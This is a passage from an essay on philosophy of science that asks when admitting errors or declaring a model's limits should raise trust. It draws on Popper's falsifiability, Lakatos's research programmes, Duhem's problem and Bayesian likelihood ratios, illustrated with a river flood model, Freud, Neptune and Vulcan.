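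The promise of reform in the first experiment had a much larger effect. Readers rated the credibility of the researcher's future work at about 2.9 when he rejected the reforms and about 4.2 when he promised to adopt some of them. Promising to adopt many made no further difference. Readers could not check the promise. If unchecked promises increase trust this much, dishonest researchers have good reason to make them too, and the more of them do, the weaker a promise becomes as evidence.

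Admitting an error can also backfire. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier study of a science blogger who admitted to overgeneralising in a post. Readers thought the blogger more honest and well-meaning but less expert. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that the researcher in their own study didn't seem less expert because he attributed his doubts to what he had since learned about methods, while the blogger's mistake may have looked like carelessness.

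All these experiments measure how much readers trust someone, not whether they should. Finding out whether people who admit to errors are more honest would require comparing their later work with that of people who don't.

### Giving the number, place and size of the errors

Forecasters may worry that a specific admission will reduce trust in them more than a vague one, and research on how stating uncertainty affects trust is mixed. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites evidence that giving patients a range for a health risk can make the source seem less credible. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* cites other studies in which openness about uncertainty increased trust, and reports that people are more likely to mistrust claims of absolute safety than admissions of uncertainty.

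Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of the experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They surveyed 10,519 people and showed some of them COVID-19 statistics with a numerical range. The range made the statistics seem slightly less trustworthy at most, and it didn't affect trust in the source. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, using topics such as climate change and immigration. Readers' existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

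Saying where the errors are likely to be can be as informative as saying how many there are. Suppose the careful historian warns that any given error has an 80% chance of being in the chapter on grain prices, which relies on a damaged archive and contains 30 of the book's 300 claims. A reviewer then finds three errors, all in that chapter. If the historian is right, the chance of this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If errors are equally likely anywhere in the book, it is about 1 in 1,100. The likelihood ratio is over 500, compared with about 1 for the statement that the book contains errors. The result is evidence that the historian knows which sources are weak, so readers have good reason to rely more on the other chapters than on that one.

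An author takes a greater risk still by stating a limit on the size of the errors. If the historian writes that no date in the book is wrong by more than five years, one date wrong by ten years will refute that claim. The river model's builders could predict that the model will miss by more than a metre on about three days next year, nearly all of them during snowmelt, and never by more than two metres. The town could check each part of that forecast against the gauge at the bridge.

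## Popper's test: what does the self-forecast forbid?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called *falsifiability*. To apply his test to a self-forecast, we ask which results the forecast forbids. If a historian promises that no date in a book is wrong by more than five years, a single date that is six years off would contradict the promise. Admitting to "some errors" forbids very little, since only a book with no errors would contradict it.

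### Einstein, Adler and the drowning child

In *Science*, a lecture about his own work, Popper (1957) recalls coming to the idea in Vienna in 1919. He was helping Alfred Adler, a psychologist who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority, in clinics for working-class children. One day he described a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained it easily without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had interpreted the earlier cases the same way, so they showed only that Adler could describe each one in his own terms.

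Popper then imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save it. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. A Freudian can attribute the murder to repression and the rescue to sublimation, the redirecting of a forbidden impulse into something admirable. Popper could not think of any behaviour that either theory would not fit. Admirers of the theories considered this their greatest strength, but he decided it was a weakness.

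Einstein's theory of gravity had just faced a very different test. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun should look slightly further from it than they do in photographs taken at night. Astronomers checked this during an eclipse in 1919 and found the shift. If it had definitely been absent, Popper says, they would have refuted the theory, and an absent shift is what everybody before Einstein would have expected. (A footnote admits that this is a little too simple, because older physics could produce about half the bending if light consists of particles. Einstein's prediction forbade that result too.)

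Popper concluded that every good scientific theory is "a prohibition", and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He didn't think failing this test made Freud and Adler wrong, and he expected much of what they said to become part of a testable psychology one day. But he denied that their clinical observations could support their theories in the meantime.

### What each kind of self-forecast forbids

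In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper divides all possible reports of single observations, true or false, into those that contradict a theory and those that the theory permits. He calls the first group the theory's *potential falsifiers*. A theory with no potential falsifiers isn't falsifiable, and a theory with more of them has more *empirical content*, meaning it gives more information about the world.

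The five kinds of self-forecast that the river model's builders could make differ greatly in what they forbid.

| Self-forecast | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| "Some predictions will be wrong" | Nothing, however long the model goes on working |
| "The model works up to four metres and fails above that" | A bad miss below four metres, or accurate predictions above |
| "It misses badly on one day in a hundred" | Strictly nothing, though some results would be very improbable |
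| "Tomorrow's prediction will miss by more than a metre" | A miss of less than a metre tomorrow |
| "Experts will reject the model" | General acceptance by experts |

"Some predictions will be wrong" claims only that a wrong prediction exists somewhere. Popper's example of such a claim is "There are white ravens", which nobody can refute by searching because there is always somewhere left to look. The admission in a preface that the book contains errors is slightly more testable, since a reviewer could in principle check every statement in the book, but nobody can check every prediction a model will ever make.

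Popper also gives an example of how to make a claim like this testable. The periodic table implied that an element with atomic number 72 existed, and chemists looked for it without success. Then Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, so chemists knew what to look for and found hafnium. The builders can make "it will fail somewhere" testable in the same way, by saying where the model will fail and what the failure will look like.

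A predicted limit X can include two claims: that a theory works below X, which forbids failure there, and that it fails above X, which forbids success there. One can be right when the other is wrong. The 620 GeV limit for Fermi's theory is only a claim that the theory fails above that energy, so its breakdown at a much lower energy didn't contradict the limit. The breakdown would have contradicted a claim that the theory works all the way up to 620 GeV.

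Setting a boundary also makes the model harder to refute. If the builders apply it at every height, a bad miss in any flood counts against it. Once they restrict it to floods of up to four metres, higher floods can no longer refute its core claims. Warning people not to rely on the model above four metres doesn't make up for this, because the warning forbids no outcome. The builders must also predict what will happen there, for example that the model's figures will be too high because the water spreads over the fields.

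Popper ranks two theories by asking whether everything that would refute one would also refute the other. "All planets move in circles" is riskier than "all planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. Likewise, "never misses by more than 50 centimetres when the river is below four metres" is riskier than "never misses by more than a metre when the river is below three metres". But this method can't rank a 50-centimetre promise that holds below three metres against a one-metre promise that holds below four. A miss of 70 centimetres with the river at two metres breaks only the 50-centimetre promise, and a miss of 1.2 metres with the river at 3.5 metres breaks only the other. The town has to decide which of these errors matters more.

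Rates are awkward for Popper's test because no number of bad days logically contradicts a rate of one in a hundred. He accepted this about all probability statements and proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as forbidden. If the builders' rate is right and the days are independent, the chance of ten or more bad days in 100 is about 1 in 13 million. The town could reasonably call that a refutation, but it should choose the threshold before it starts counting. Popper likewise demanded that psychoanalysts decide in advance what would count as a refutation, since they had never agreed on what a patient could say or do that would refute psychoanalysis itself.

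### Rescuing a forecast after it fails

Even a forecast that forbids a lot is safe from refutation if its defenders explain away every result that contradicts it. *Falsifiability* describes four ways of doing this. Popper calls them *conventionalist stratagems*, after the view that laws of nature are human conventions, which no observation can overturn.

Suppose the river model misses by two metres when the river is only three metres high. The builders could add an assumption, for example that a fallen tree dammed a stream that day. They could change a definition, so that "below four metres" now refers to the level further upstream. They could say that whoever read the gauge was careless or lying. Or they could blame the engineer who ran the model and insist that a better one would have got the right forecast from the same equations.

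Any of these explanations might be true, and Popper grants that physicists are sometimes right to distrust an observer, such as one who reports occult phenomena. He also concedes that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form alone whether it is falsifiable, because that depends on how people treat it. He therefore sets rules for a theory's defenders. They may add an assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute. If they change a definition, they have a new theory and must test it again. They must answer an unwelcome experiment with another experiment, and they can't appeal to derivations that nobody has produced yet.

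These rules take care to apply, and Popper himself once made a mistake with them. After Michelson and Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink slightly. Popper dismissed this as a rescue with no testable consequences. He later admitted in a note that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had shown he was wrong, although he still considered the suggestion less testable than Einstein's special relativity.

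Rules of conduct can't remove another difficulty, usually named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Nobody tests a theory on its own. To predict tomorrow's river level, the builders need rainfall figures and working gauges as well as their equations. When the prediction is wrong, they can deduce only that something they relied on was wrong.

An apparent failure below four metres doesn't automatically refute the builders' boundary, because the gauge may be wrong. Likewise, if a wrong gauge reading explains an apparent failure at five metres, that failure is no evidence that the builders were right about the fields.

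Suppose an outsider is 90% sure that the model never misses badly below four metres. The gauge breaks on 2% of days, and when it does, the model always appears to miss badly. If the builders are wrong about the boundary, the model also misses badly on 5% of the days when the gauge works. One apparent miss should then lower the outsider's confidence from 90% to about 72%. The outsider can return to 90% only if an inspector finds that the gauge was broken. If it was working, the builders' claim is refuted.

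Refusing to abandon a theory at the first bad result is therefore not a sign of bad faith. Butterflies and Wheels' *Was Freud a Pseudoscientist?* notes that many scientists have kept theories despite data that seemed to contradict them and later turned out to be right. It considers it a stronger accusation against Freud that he reported his theory as confirmed when he must have known he couldn't say so.

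### Excuses that belong to the theory

Popper's stratagems are mostly things that defenders do after a failure, but some theories include the excuse from the start. In *Here be Dragons*, Boudry (2011) draws on work with Johan Braeckman to distinguish *immunizing strategies*, which are arguments that defenders bring in from outside to protect a belief system, from *epistemic defence mechanisms*, which are part of the belief system itself. Boudry concedes that the two are often hard to tell apart, because an excuse invented in an emergency can become doctrine.

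Built-in excuses are the more deceptive of the two when they take the form of a self-forecast. The defenders can show that they predicted the failure and that it follows from their theory, so nobody can accuse them of hindsight. But everybody else may have expected the same failure.

Boudry describes five types, each of which can take either form. One is the moving target, a claim that people can read broadly or narrowly as needed. When Christ failed to return in 1873–74 as predicted, members of the movement now known as Jehovah's Witnesses argued that he had returned invisibly. Another is the cause that people infer only from its effects. A water diviner left his failures out of his results, explaining that his powers weren't working at those times and he had only been guessing. Freud used libido, or sexual energy, in a similar way. He held that healthy people have the same repressed wishes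 as neurotic ones, and that the amount of libido involved determines who falls ill. He admitted that he could postulate this amount only after the illness had appeared.

Boudry's third type is conspiracy thinking, in which hidden opponents supposedly forge the contrary evidence. The fourth is changing the rules of the debate, as when some alternative healers reject clinical trials on the grounds that every patient is unique. If that were a good reason, the healers couldn't learn anything from their own past patients either. The last is the invisible escape clause. In 1857 Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the earth with the geological marks of great age already in place, so the evidence for an old earth was what his theory led people to expect.

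Parapsychologists, who study supposed psychic powers, have made several self-forecasts that also excuse their failures. Some say that sceptics give off a negative influence, so experiments will fail when sceptics are present. John Beloff described a "decline effect", in which psychics lose their powers as researchers test them more. These forecasts are falsifiable because they forbid some results, such as a psychic who keeps succeeding in front of sceptics. But their success is not evidence for psychic powers, because anyone who attributes apparent psychic successes to cheating or sloppy methods expects the same pattern.

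A better experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers could keep all the controls the same and hide a sceptic behind a one-way mirror in a random half of the sessions, without telling anyone in the room. Scores should drop in those sessions if sceptics suppress psychic powers, but the sceptic should make no difference if there are no powers to suppress.

### When critics behave as predicted

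The best-known built-in excuse is Freud's claim that his critics were resisting him as his patients did. Boudry compares it with the way some Marxists dismiss criticism as an expression of the critic's class. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, similarly told his followers that everyone who attacked the organisation had crimes to hide.

If critics are as likely to reject the theory when it is false as when it is true, as the neurologists of Vienna illustrated, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1. An analyst who had collected a thousand hostile reviews would have no more evidence than one who had collected none, because multiplying the ratios together still gives 1.

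The forecast may also help cause the hostility. Popper coined the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, because in the myth an oracle's prophecy sets off the events that lead Oedipus to kill his father. A critic who raises an objection and receives a diagnosis in reply has a new reason to be angry, whether or not the theory is true.

Popper went further and claimed that Freud's theory as a whole "simply does not have potential falsifiers", as Grünbaum quotes him in *The degeneration of Popper's theory of demarcation*. Grünbaum was a severe critic of psychoanalysis, but he told the website Simply Charly that the theory is "demonstrably falsifiable". One of his examples is Freud's claim that paranoia comes from repressed homosexual desire. In 1915 Freud described a woman whose delusions were about a man and acknowledged that her case seemed to contradict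 this claim. After a second interview he concluded that the original persecutor in her mind was an older woman, and kept the theory.

Grünbaum wanted to separate what a theory claims from its followers' reluctance to accept evidence against it. Boudry doubts that anyone has the authority to say where the theory stops and the excuses begin, particularly when the excuses follow from its central concepts. The paranoia case partly supports both views, because Freud's claim was definite enough for one patient to threaten it, but he then found a way to save it. Even if Grünbaum is right about paranoia, the forecast of resistance is no more informative. The weakness of that forecast also doesn't make the rest of psychoanalysis untestable, as Popper thought it was.

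A forecast of rejection is testable if it specifies who will object, to what and how, and if these details differ from what ordinary disagreement would produce. A psychoanalyst could predict that the strongest objections will come from people who had already scored high on a measure of repression administered by someone else. These people should object more to claims about childhood sexuality than to equally well-supported claims about memory, and just as much when the evidence is good as when it is weak.

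That last prediction is easy to try out. Give ten readers an invented report of an excellent trial in which psychoanalysis worked. If resistance drives the objections, perhaps 80% of readers will object however good the trial is. If readers respond to evidence, perhaps only 30% will. Should eight of the ten object, the likelihood ratio is about 200 in favour of resistance, and should only three object, it is about 340 to 1 against. A report of a terrible trial would be useless for this purpose, because both views predict that most readers will object to it. (Even eight objections would show only that something other than the evidence was at work, which might be loyalty to a rival school.)

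### Predicted cover-ups

A conspiracy theory usually includes the claim that the conspirators hid what they did, so it predicts missing and forged documents. Boudry cites the historian David Jacobs, who believes that aliens abduct people. Jacobs attributes the thin evidence to the aliens clouding their victims' memories, and the public's disbelief to the aliens encouraging it.

Several philosophers reject conspiracy theories as a class because they consider them "self-sealing". M. Giulia Napolitano defines a conspiracy theory as a belief in a conspiracy that its holder would keep whatever the evidence. Others, known as particularists, think people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, and they have a good case against the blanket dismissal. Defenders of any theory can blame a bad result on something else (Duhem's problem), and real conspirators do hide things. Brian Keeley,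 who raised the worry about falsifiability in 1999, pointed out that applying it strictly would have made people give up on Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair too early.

Particularists also question whether believers are immune to evidence, since support for the claim is mostly anecdotal. Costello and colleagues found that short, evidence-based conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the effect lasted.

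This shows that a believer may reasonably hold on to a theory when the evidence is missing, but not that the missing evidence supports the theory. As with the fifth column that committed no sabotage, finding nothing counts slightly against the conspiracy, because investigators are even more likely to find nothing if there was no plot. A very competent cover-up would raise the likelihood ratio to 1 at most.

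A cover-up also becomes less likely as believers add more people to it. Suppose three laboratories have contradicted the theory, and each independently has a 5% chance of being willing to lie. The chance that all three would lie is then 1 in 8,000. It is higher if they all answer to the same person, but then the believer should be able to name that person and give some evidence of the connection.

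A predicted cover-up can be strong evidence if it is specific. Suppose someone claims that two managers at a company deleted their emails to each other from one particular week in March, and an auditor then finds exactly that gap and no others. If the chance of this finding was 60% if the claim is true and 1% if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 60. The Watergate investigation turned up similar evidence: a White House tape from three days after the burglary had an erased stretch of 18½ minutes. An archive that contained nothing incriminating would have been far less suspicious.

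### What a forecast earns by surviving

Popper's test is most useful before the result comes in, when an outsider can ask what the forecast forbids. It is less useful afterwards, because Popper would say only that a forecast which passes a severe test is "corroborated". As Norton points out in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, this just means that it has survived. Popper went no further because he rejected *induction*, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. He agreed with David Hume that nobody could justify it without arguing in a circle.

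If the river model has stayed accurate below four metres in twenty floods, the council also needs to know whether to trust it in the next one. That is a question about induction, which Norton argues scientists rely on all the time. When sceptics attacked evolutionary biology and climate science, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defended them with sustained inductive arguments. Norton adds that even Einstein, who had inspired Popper, had no special attachment to falsification and used whatever method suited the problem.

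The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the record supports the builders, which Popper's account leaves out. Suppose a rival claims that the model fails in one flood in ten even below four metres. The chance of twenty floods without a failure is about 12% if the rival is right and 100% if the builders are, so the record favours the builders by about 8 to 1. Against a rival who expects one failure in a hundred floods, the same record favours them by about 1.2 to 1, and the council would have to wait for many more floods to tell who is right.

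## Lakatos's test: does admitting limits lead to new discoveries?

While the council waits for more floods, it can watch how the builders respond each time the model fails. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought such responses were the right thing to judge. In a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he accepted Duhem's point that a single failure settles little, and asked instead whether the changes defenders make to save a theory lead to discoveries.

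### Research programmes

Lakatos called a series of theories with the same basic ideas a *research programme*. Its *hard core* consists of claims its supporters have decided not to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. The *protective belt* around the core consists of other assumptions, such as how many planets there are and how well telescopes work. When a prediction fails, supporters change something in the belt and keep the core.

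Popper's conventionalist stratagems work in much the same way, so Lakatos had to separate good changes from bad ones. He called a change *theoretically progressive* if the new version of the theory predicts a fact that people previously had no reason to expect. The change is also *empirically progressive* if observations confirm some of its new predictions. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions, and *degenerating* otherwise. Lakatos required every change to predict something new, but he required only occasional confirmation.

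A programme also has a *positive heuristic*, a rough plan for improving its models that supporters can follow without waiting for anything to go wrong. Newton started with a single point-sized planet moving around a fixed sun. He knew this was false because, under his own third law, the planet also pulls on the sun. So he had both move around their common centre of gravity, then added more planets, gave them size, and eventually added the pull of the planets on one another. Lakatos argues that Newton could foresee most of these steps from the start, and that the failures of the early versions were therefore "fully expected".

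Newton's followers knew what their simple model of orbits left out and could calculate the effect, so their predictions of its errors were far more useful than a general admission that it was imperfect. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut worked out that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay the return of Halley's comet by 618 days, and the comet arrived within about a month of the date he gave.

### The misbehaving planet

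Lakatos imagines a physicist before Einstein who uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. The planet strays from that path, so the physicist suggests that an unknown planet is pulling it off course. The physicist calculates where this second planet must be, but it is too small for any existing telescope to detect. Astronomers spend three years building a bigger telescope and still don't find the planet.

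The physicist now suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet. Scientists send up a satellite, but it doesn't detect the cloud. Perhaps a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, so they send up another satellite, which finds no field. Then either someone proposes another explanation or the matter is forgotten.

Newton's supporters would have celebrated a victory if they had found the planet, the cloud or the field, yet they didn't doubt his theory after any of the three failed searches. Lakatos first uses the story to argue that even Newton's theory forbids nothing on its own. Later in the essay he presents it as an example of progress, because each suggestion predicted something new, and he says that observers eventually confirmed every prediction. In the original story, though, the physicist makes three new predictions and confirms none of them. By Lakatos's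 own definitions, that work is theoretically progressive but still degenerating.

The explanation gets less probable with each added step, as a cover-up does when it needs more people. If an outsider gives the planet a 30% chance, and each further step a 30% chance given the ones before it, the whole explanation has a less than 3% chance of being true. The physicist would deserve a lot of credit for finding the field, but until then an outsider should regard the theory as having an unsolved problem.

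### Limits and exceptions

The same test applies to a series of declared failures. Suppose the river model's builders declare its four-metre limit beforehand and add that water on the fields will drain back slowly. After a big flood, the river should then take two days longer to go down than the model predicts. Nobody has noticed such a delay before. If it occurs after the next big flood, the builders have made a discovery by working out what happens beyond their model's limit.

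Another team sets no limits in advance. When their model misses in March, they say it doesn't apply during snowmelt. When it misses in June, they exclude thunderstorms. By the end of the year it has missed on 35 days out of 365, and they have found a reason to exclude each one. The model has a perfect record on the other 330 days, but the town has learned nothing new about the river.

Barnes's *The Paradox of Predictivism* gives a simpler example of the same habit. Someone who believes that all bread is nourishing hears that bread from one region of France is poisonous, and changes the claim to "all bread is nourishing except bread from that region". The new claim fits every known fact, but it seems unimpressive.

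Physicists working on Niels Bohr's theory of the atom made both kinds of change. The theory predicted that atoms would emit light at certain frequencies, some of which never appeared. Wolfgang Pauli explained the gaps with his exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. The principle also changed how physicists understood the periodic table and predicted facts that were still unknown.

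Bohr's formula for light from molecules contained the term m², where m is a whole number, and it gave frequencies in the proportion 1, 3, 5 and so on. Experiments contradicted this, so physicists replaced m² with m(m + 1), which gives 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the formula fitted. Lakatos calls the change "sadly ad hoc" because their only reason for it was the measurements. Wave mechanics, the theory that replaced Bohr's, later explained why the change was correct. So an exception or a patch can be true even when the people who add it have given no good reason to believe it, but it doesn't count in favour of the theory they were trying to save.

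### Neptune and Vulcan

Newton's supporters twice defended his theory by proposing an unknown planet, with opposite results. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where an unseen planet could be causing the deviation, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position. The philosopher John Worrall considers this perhaps the most famous breakthrough to come from keeping a theory and rejecting an assumption used with it.

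In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by an estimated 38 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He proposed that unknown matter lay even closer to the sun, either a planet or a group of small bodies. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the sun, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. They searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Einstein showed that his theory of gravity explained the shift without an extra planet.

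Probably nobody could have known for certain in 1859 that Vulcan would turn out differently from Neptune. Both repairs came after a failure and predicted something new, and Le Verrier had been right about Neptune, which was a good reason to take him seriously.

An astronomer in 1859 should have been less confident about Vulcan than about Neptune, but had no reason to rule it out. Le Verrier had been able to tell observers where to point their telescopes to find Neptune. For Vulcan, he could calculate from Mercury's orbit how heavy the planet would have to be at a given distance from the sun, but not where it would be on a particular day. He also realised that a single planet of the required mass should have been bright enough for people to notice during an eclipse.

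The failed searches gave astronomers reason to doubt that Vulcan existed. Suppose an astronomer starts out 70% sure that it exists, and each eclipse search has an independent 60% chance of finding it if it does. The astronomer should be 48% sure after one empty search, 27% after two and 13% after three. Supporters could reasonably call each search inconclusive, but together the searches made Vulcan unlikely.

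### Does it matter who knew what, and when?

Lakatos at first took a "new" fact to be one that nobody expected when the theory appeared. He noticed that, oddly, this made progress depend on when the experiments were done. If a scientist published four versions of a theory and experiments then confirmed new predictions from each, that would count as progress, but if other people had already done all the experiments, the same versions and evidence would count as degenerating.

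Philosophers had been arguing about such cases since the nineteenth century. A theory *accommodates* a fact if someone built it to fit that fact, and in much of this debate it *predicts* a fact if nobody did. In 1819 Augustin Fresnel entered a French competition with an essay arguing that light is a wave. Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that this implied a bright spot in the middle of a disk's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, William Whewell argued that a theory can't predict such a surprising result by chance, so it must be true. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes may "impress the ignorant vulgar" but shouldn't carry special weight with scientists. The economist John Maynard Keynes later explained their appeal by arguing that people who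 propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, gives the hypothesis more support.

Barnes describes two financial advisers who explain the last five years of prices equally well. One gave her explanation before the five years began, and the other afterwards. Most people would hire the first, but that preference seems to make the evidence for a theory depend on its author's biography, which many philosophers consider absurd. Barnes calls this the paradox of predictivism.

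The river example suggests a solution. Suppose the model has been tested on ten floods and missed badly in the three highest. If its misses had nothing to do with height, the chance of this would be only 1 in 120. So if its builders said beforehand that it would fail in the highest floods, they have good evidence for that limit.

Builders who start looking afterwards can also try other measurements, such as temperature, wind, rainfall and date. For each one, they could count a match if the misses had either the three highest values or the three lowest, so the chance of a match by luck is 1 in 60. With 40 unrelated measurements to try, there is a 49% chance that at least one will match. If a real limit would certainly have produced such a pattern, the likelihood ratio is 120 for the builders who named height in advance and about 2 for those who searched. Both groups may announce the same limit,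 but the second would have found something to announce about half the time even if there was no limit.

In this example, the date matters because an outsider can learn from it how the builders chose their limit. So Worrall asks whether someone needed the data to construct the theory. If the builders calculate the four-metre limit from a survey of the river banks, even floods from the last century can support it, because nobody used them to set it. If they instead set the limit using the misses, the misses show where the limit is, assuming there is one, but are much weaker evidence that height matters at all.

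Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. In one of his examples, physicists shine sodium light through two slits and use the resulting bands to calculate its wavelength. The calculation assumes that light is a wave, so those bands don't independently support the assumption. If the physicists then use the wavelength to correctly predict what will happen with one slit, the result supports the wave theory too. Mercury's shift was already known by 1915, but the philosopher Elie Zahar argued that it still counted as new for Einstein's theory because Einstein hadn't used it to construct the theory.

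Data can also be good evidence for a claim that was constructed from them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a class's average test score. A teacher calculates the average from the scores, so it is bound to fit them, but the scores are still excellent evidence for it.

Patrick Maher imagines one person who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and another who sees the tosses first and recites them. Both then say that the next toss will be heads. The odds against guessing all 99 tosses are about 600 billion billion billion to one, so the first person probably has a reliable method and deserves more trust. But as Marc Lange points out, this advantage mostly disappears if the tosses simply alternate between heads and tails, since everyone can see the pattern. Declaring a limit early is likewise most valuable when outsiders can't judge the reasoning behind it. If the builders can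 show the town a survey of the banks, it matters much less when they first mentioned the limit.

Kataria (2016) tested how people judge such cases in *Confirmation*, a survey experiment with students. The students considered predicted evidence stronger than accommodated evidence and took successful prediction as a sign that the scientist knew more. In the working-paper version of *Confirmation*, Kataria objects that support should ideally depend only on the hypothesis and the evidence, not on who proposed the hypothesis. The experiment can't show whether the students were right, but by Maher's argument, their reaction seems sensible for people who know little else about the scientist.

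### When it is reasonable to blame an assumption

*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) tries to show why supporters of Newton were often right to blame something other than his theory when its predictions failed. Its example is the moon, which seemed to be gradually speeding up. When Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, astronomers considered it a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the same observations now contradicted the theory, but astronomers hardly worried. They gave up the assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

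Dorling argues that this apparent double standard was rational, given what astronomers believed at the time. He supposes that they were 90% sure of Newton's theory and, independently, 60% sure of the assumption. If the assumption was false, the observed result was equally likely whether Newton was right or wrong. If the assumption was true, Newton's theory ruled the result out, and so did nearly all its rivals. Dorling estimates that only 2% of them, weighted by how probable astronomers thought they were, would have predicted it.

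| Newton's theory | Assumption | Prior probability | Relative chance of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.4012. Cases where Newton's theory is true contribute 0.36 to that total, so the theory's probability falls only from 90% to 89.7%. Cases where the assumption is true contribute 0.0012, so its probability falls from 60% to 0.3%.

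The theory survives because its rivals did no better at predicting the result, not simply because astronomers trusted it more to begin with. Even if they had been 60% sure of the theory and 90% sure of the assumption, the theory would have dropped only to 56%, and the assumption to about 7%. If they had been 90% sure of the theory and 99% sure of the assumption, the theory would have dropped to 75% with Dorling's 2%, but to about 8% if every rival had predicted the result.

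Dorling thinks Karl Marx was in that last position. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose, as most rival theories would have led people to expect. Marx had also been nearly certain of the assumptions that his defenders would have to give up to explain the failure.

Newton's theory could not fully account for the shift in Mercury's perihelion. Before 1915 this failure counted little against it, because no rival theory explained the shift better. Once Einstein's theory gave the right figure, the failure became strong evidence against Newton's. Lakatos says that this turned "a dull anomaly into a brilliant 'refutation'".

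A failed prediction can raise the probability of a theory. Physicists who thought that magnetism came from tiny circulating electric currents predicted an effect in what is now called the Einstein–de Haas experiment. In Dorling's account, the effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of 2. They still treated the result as strong support, because hardly any other theory would have predicted such an effect. Other results would have counted against the theory.

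All these calculations depend on Dorling's guesses about what astronomers believed. Hartmann (2024) doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed, and notes that Mayo called the moon example "Dorling's Homework Problem". Defenders of any theory can say that only 2% of its rivals would explain the latest failure. But an outsider can check by asking the rivals' supporters what they would have predicted, and by asking someone to measure whatever the defenders blame. The astronomers' excuse about the moon led to a discovery when they eventually confirmed that the tides slow the earth's rotation.

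### How long to wait

Lakatos warned against dropping a programme too early. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, lagged behind a rival approach for decades before it explained in 1905 why tiny particles jiggle in a liquid. Paul Feyerabend, in the volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, objected that such leniency leaves the standard with no practical force. A programme that seems to be declining may be starting a long advance, so he asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A time limit would give scientists a point at which to quit, but Lakatos would then risk rejecting good theories too soon, as he said Popper's rules would.

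Lakatos argues that degeneration alone isn't enough to eliminate a programme. Scientists also need a rival that explains the programme's past successes and goes on to predict more. In an essay reprinted in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), he adds that people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record and the risk they are taking, but that journals and funding bodies don't have to support them.

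Feyerabend is right that Lakatos's test gives scientists no rule for when to abandon a framework. But an outsider usually has a deadline for choosing one. If the council must choose a river model by October, it can compare the models' records then, and the losing team can keep working on its model.

### A record sheet

To make that comparison, the council needs a list of every failure each team declared or explained away, including the limits that led to no discoveries. Otherwise it can't tell whether a team's one productive limit was the only one it tried or one of forty.

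| Declared failure or explanation | Stated in advance? | What did it forbid? | New prediction confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the river model's predictions will be wrong | Yes | Nothing | No |
| The river model fails above four metres, and big floods take two days longer to go down | Yes | Accurate predictions above four metres, or no delay | Yes, if a big flood shows the delay |
| The other team's model doesn't apply during snowmelt | No | Nothing | No |
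| Simple orbits fail because planets pull on comets | Yes | Halley's comet returning without a delay | Yes |
| An unknown planet is pulling on Uranus | No | No planet near Le Verrier's position | Yes, Neptune |
| Unknown matter is pulling on Mercury | No | Repeated thorough searches finding nothing | No |

The teams should fill in the first three columns before anyone collects the next result. A "no" in the second column is a reason for caution, but the Neptune case shows that it isn't always disqualifying. If the third column's entry is "nothing", the declaration can't support the model, however early the team made it. The last column may have to stay open for a while, so each team should write down when it expects an answer. Le Verrier could reasonably have left Vulcan's entry open in 1860, but after several more eclipses his followers should have been ready to write "no".

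## Can a framework audit itself?

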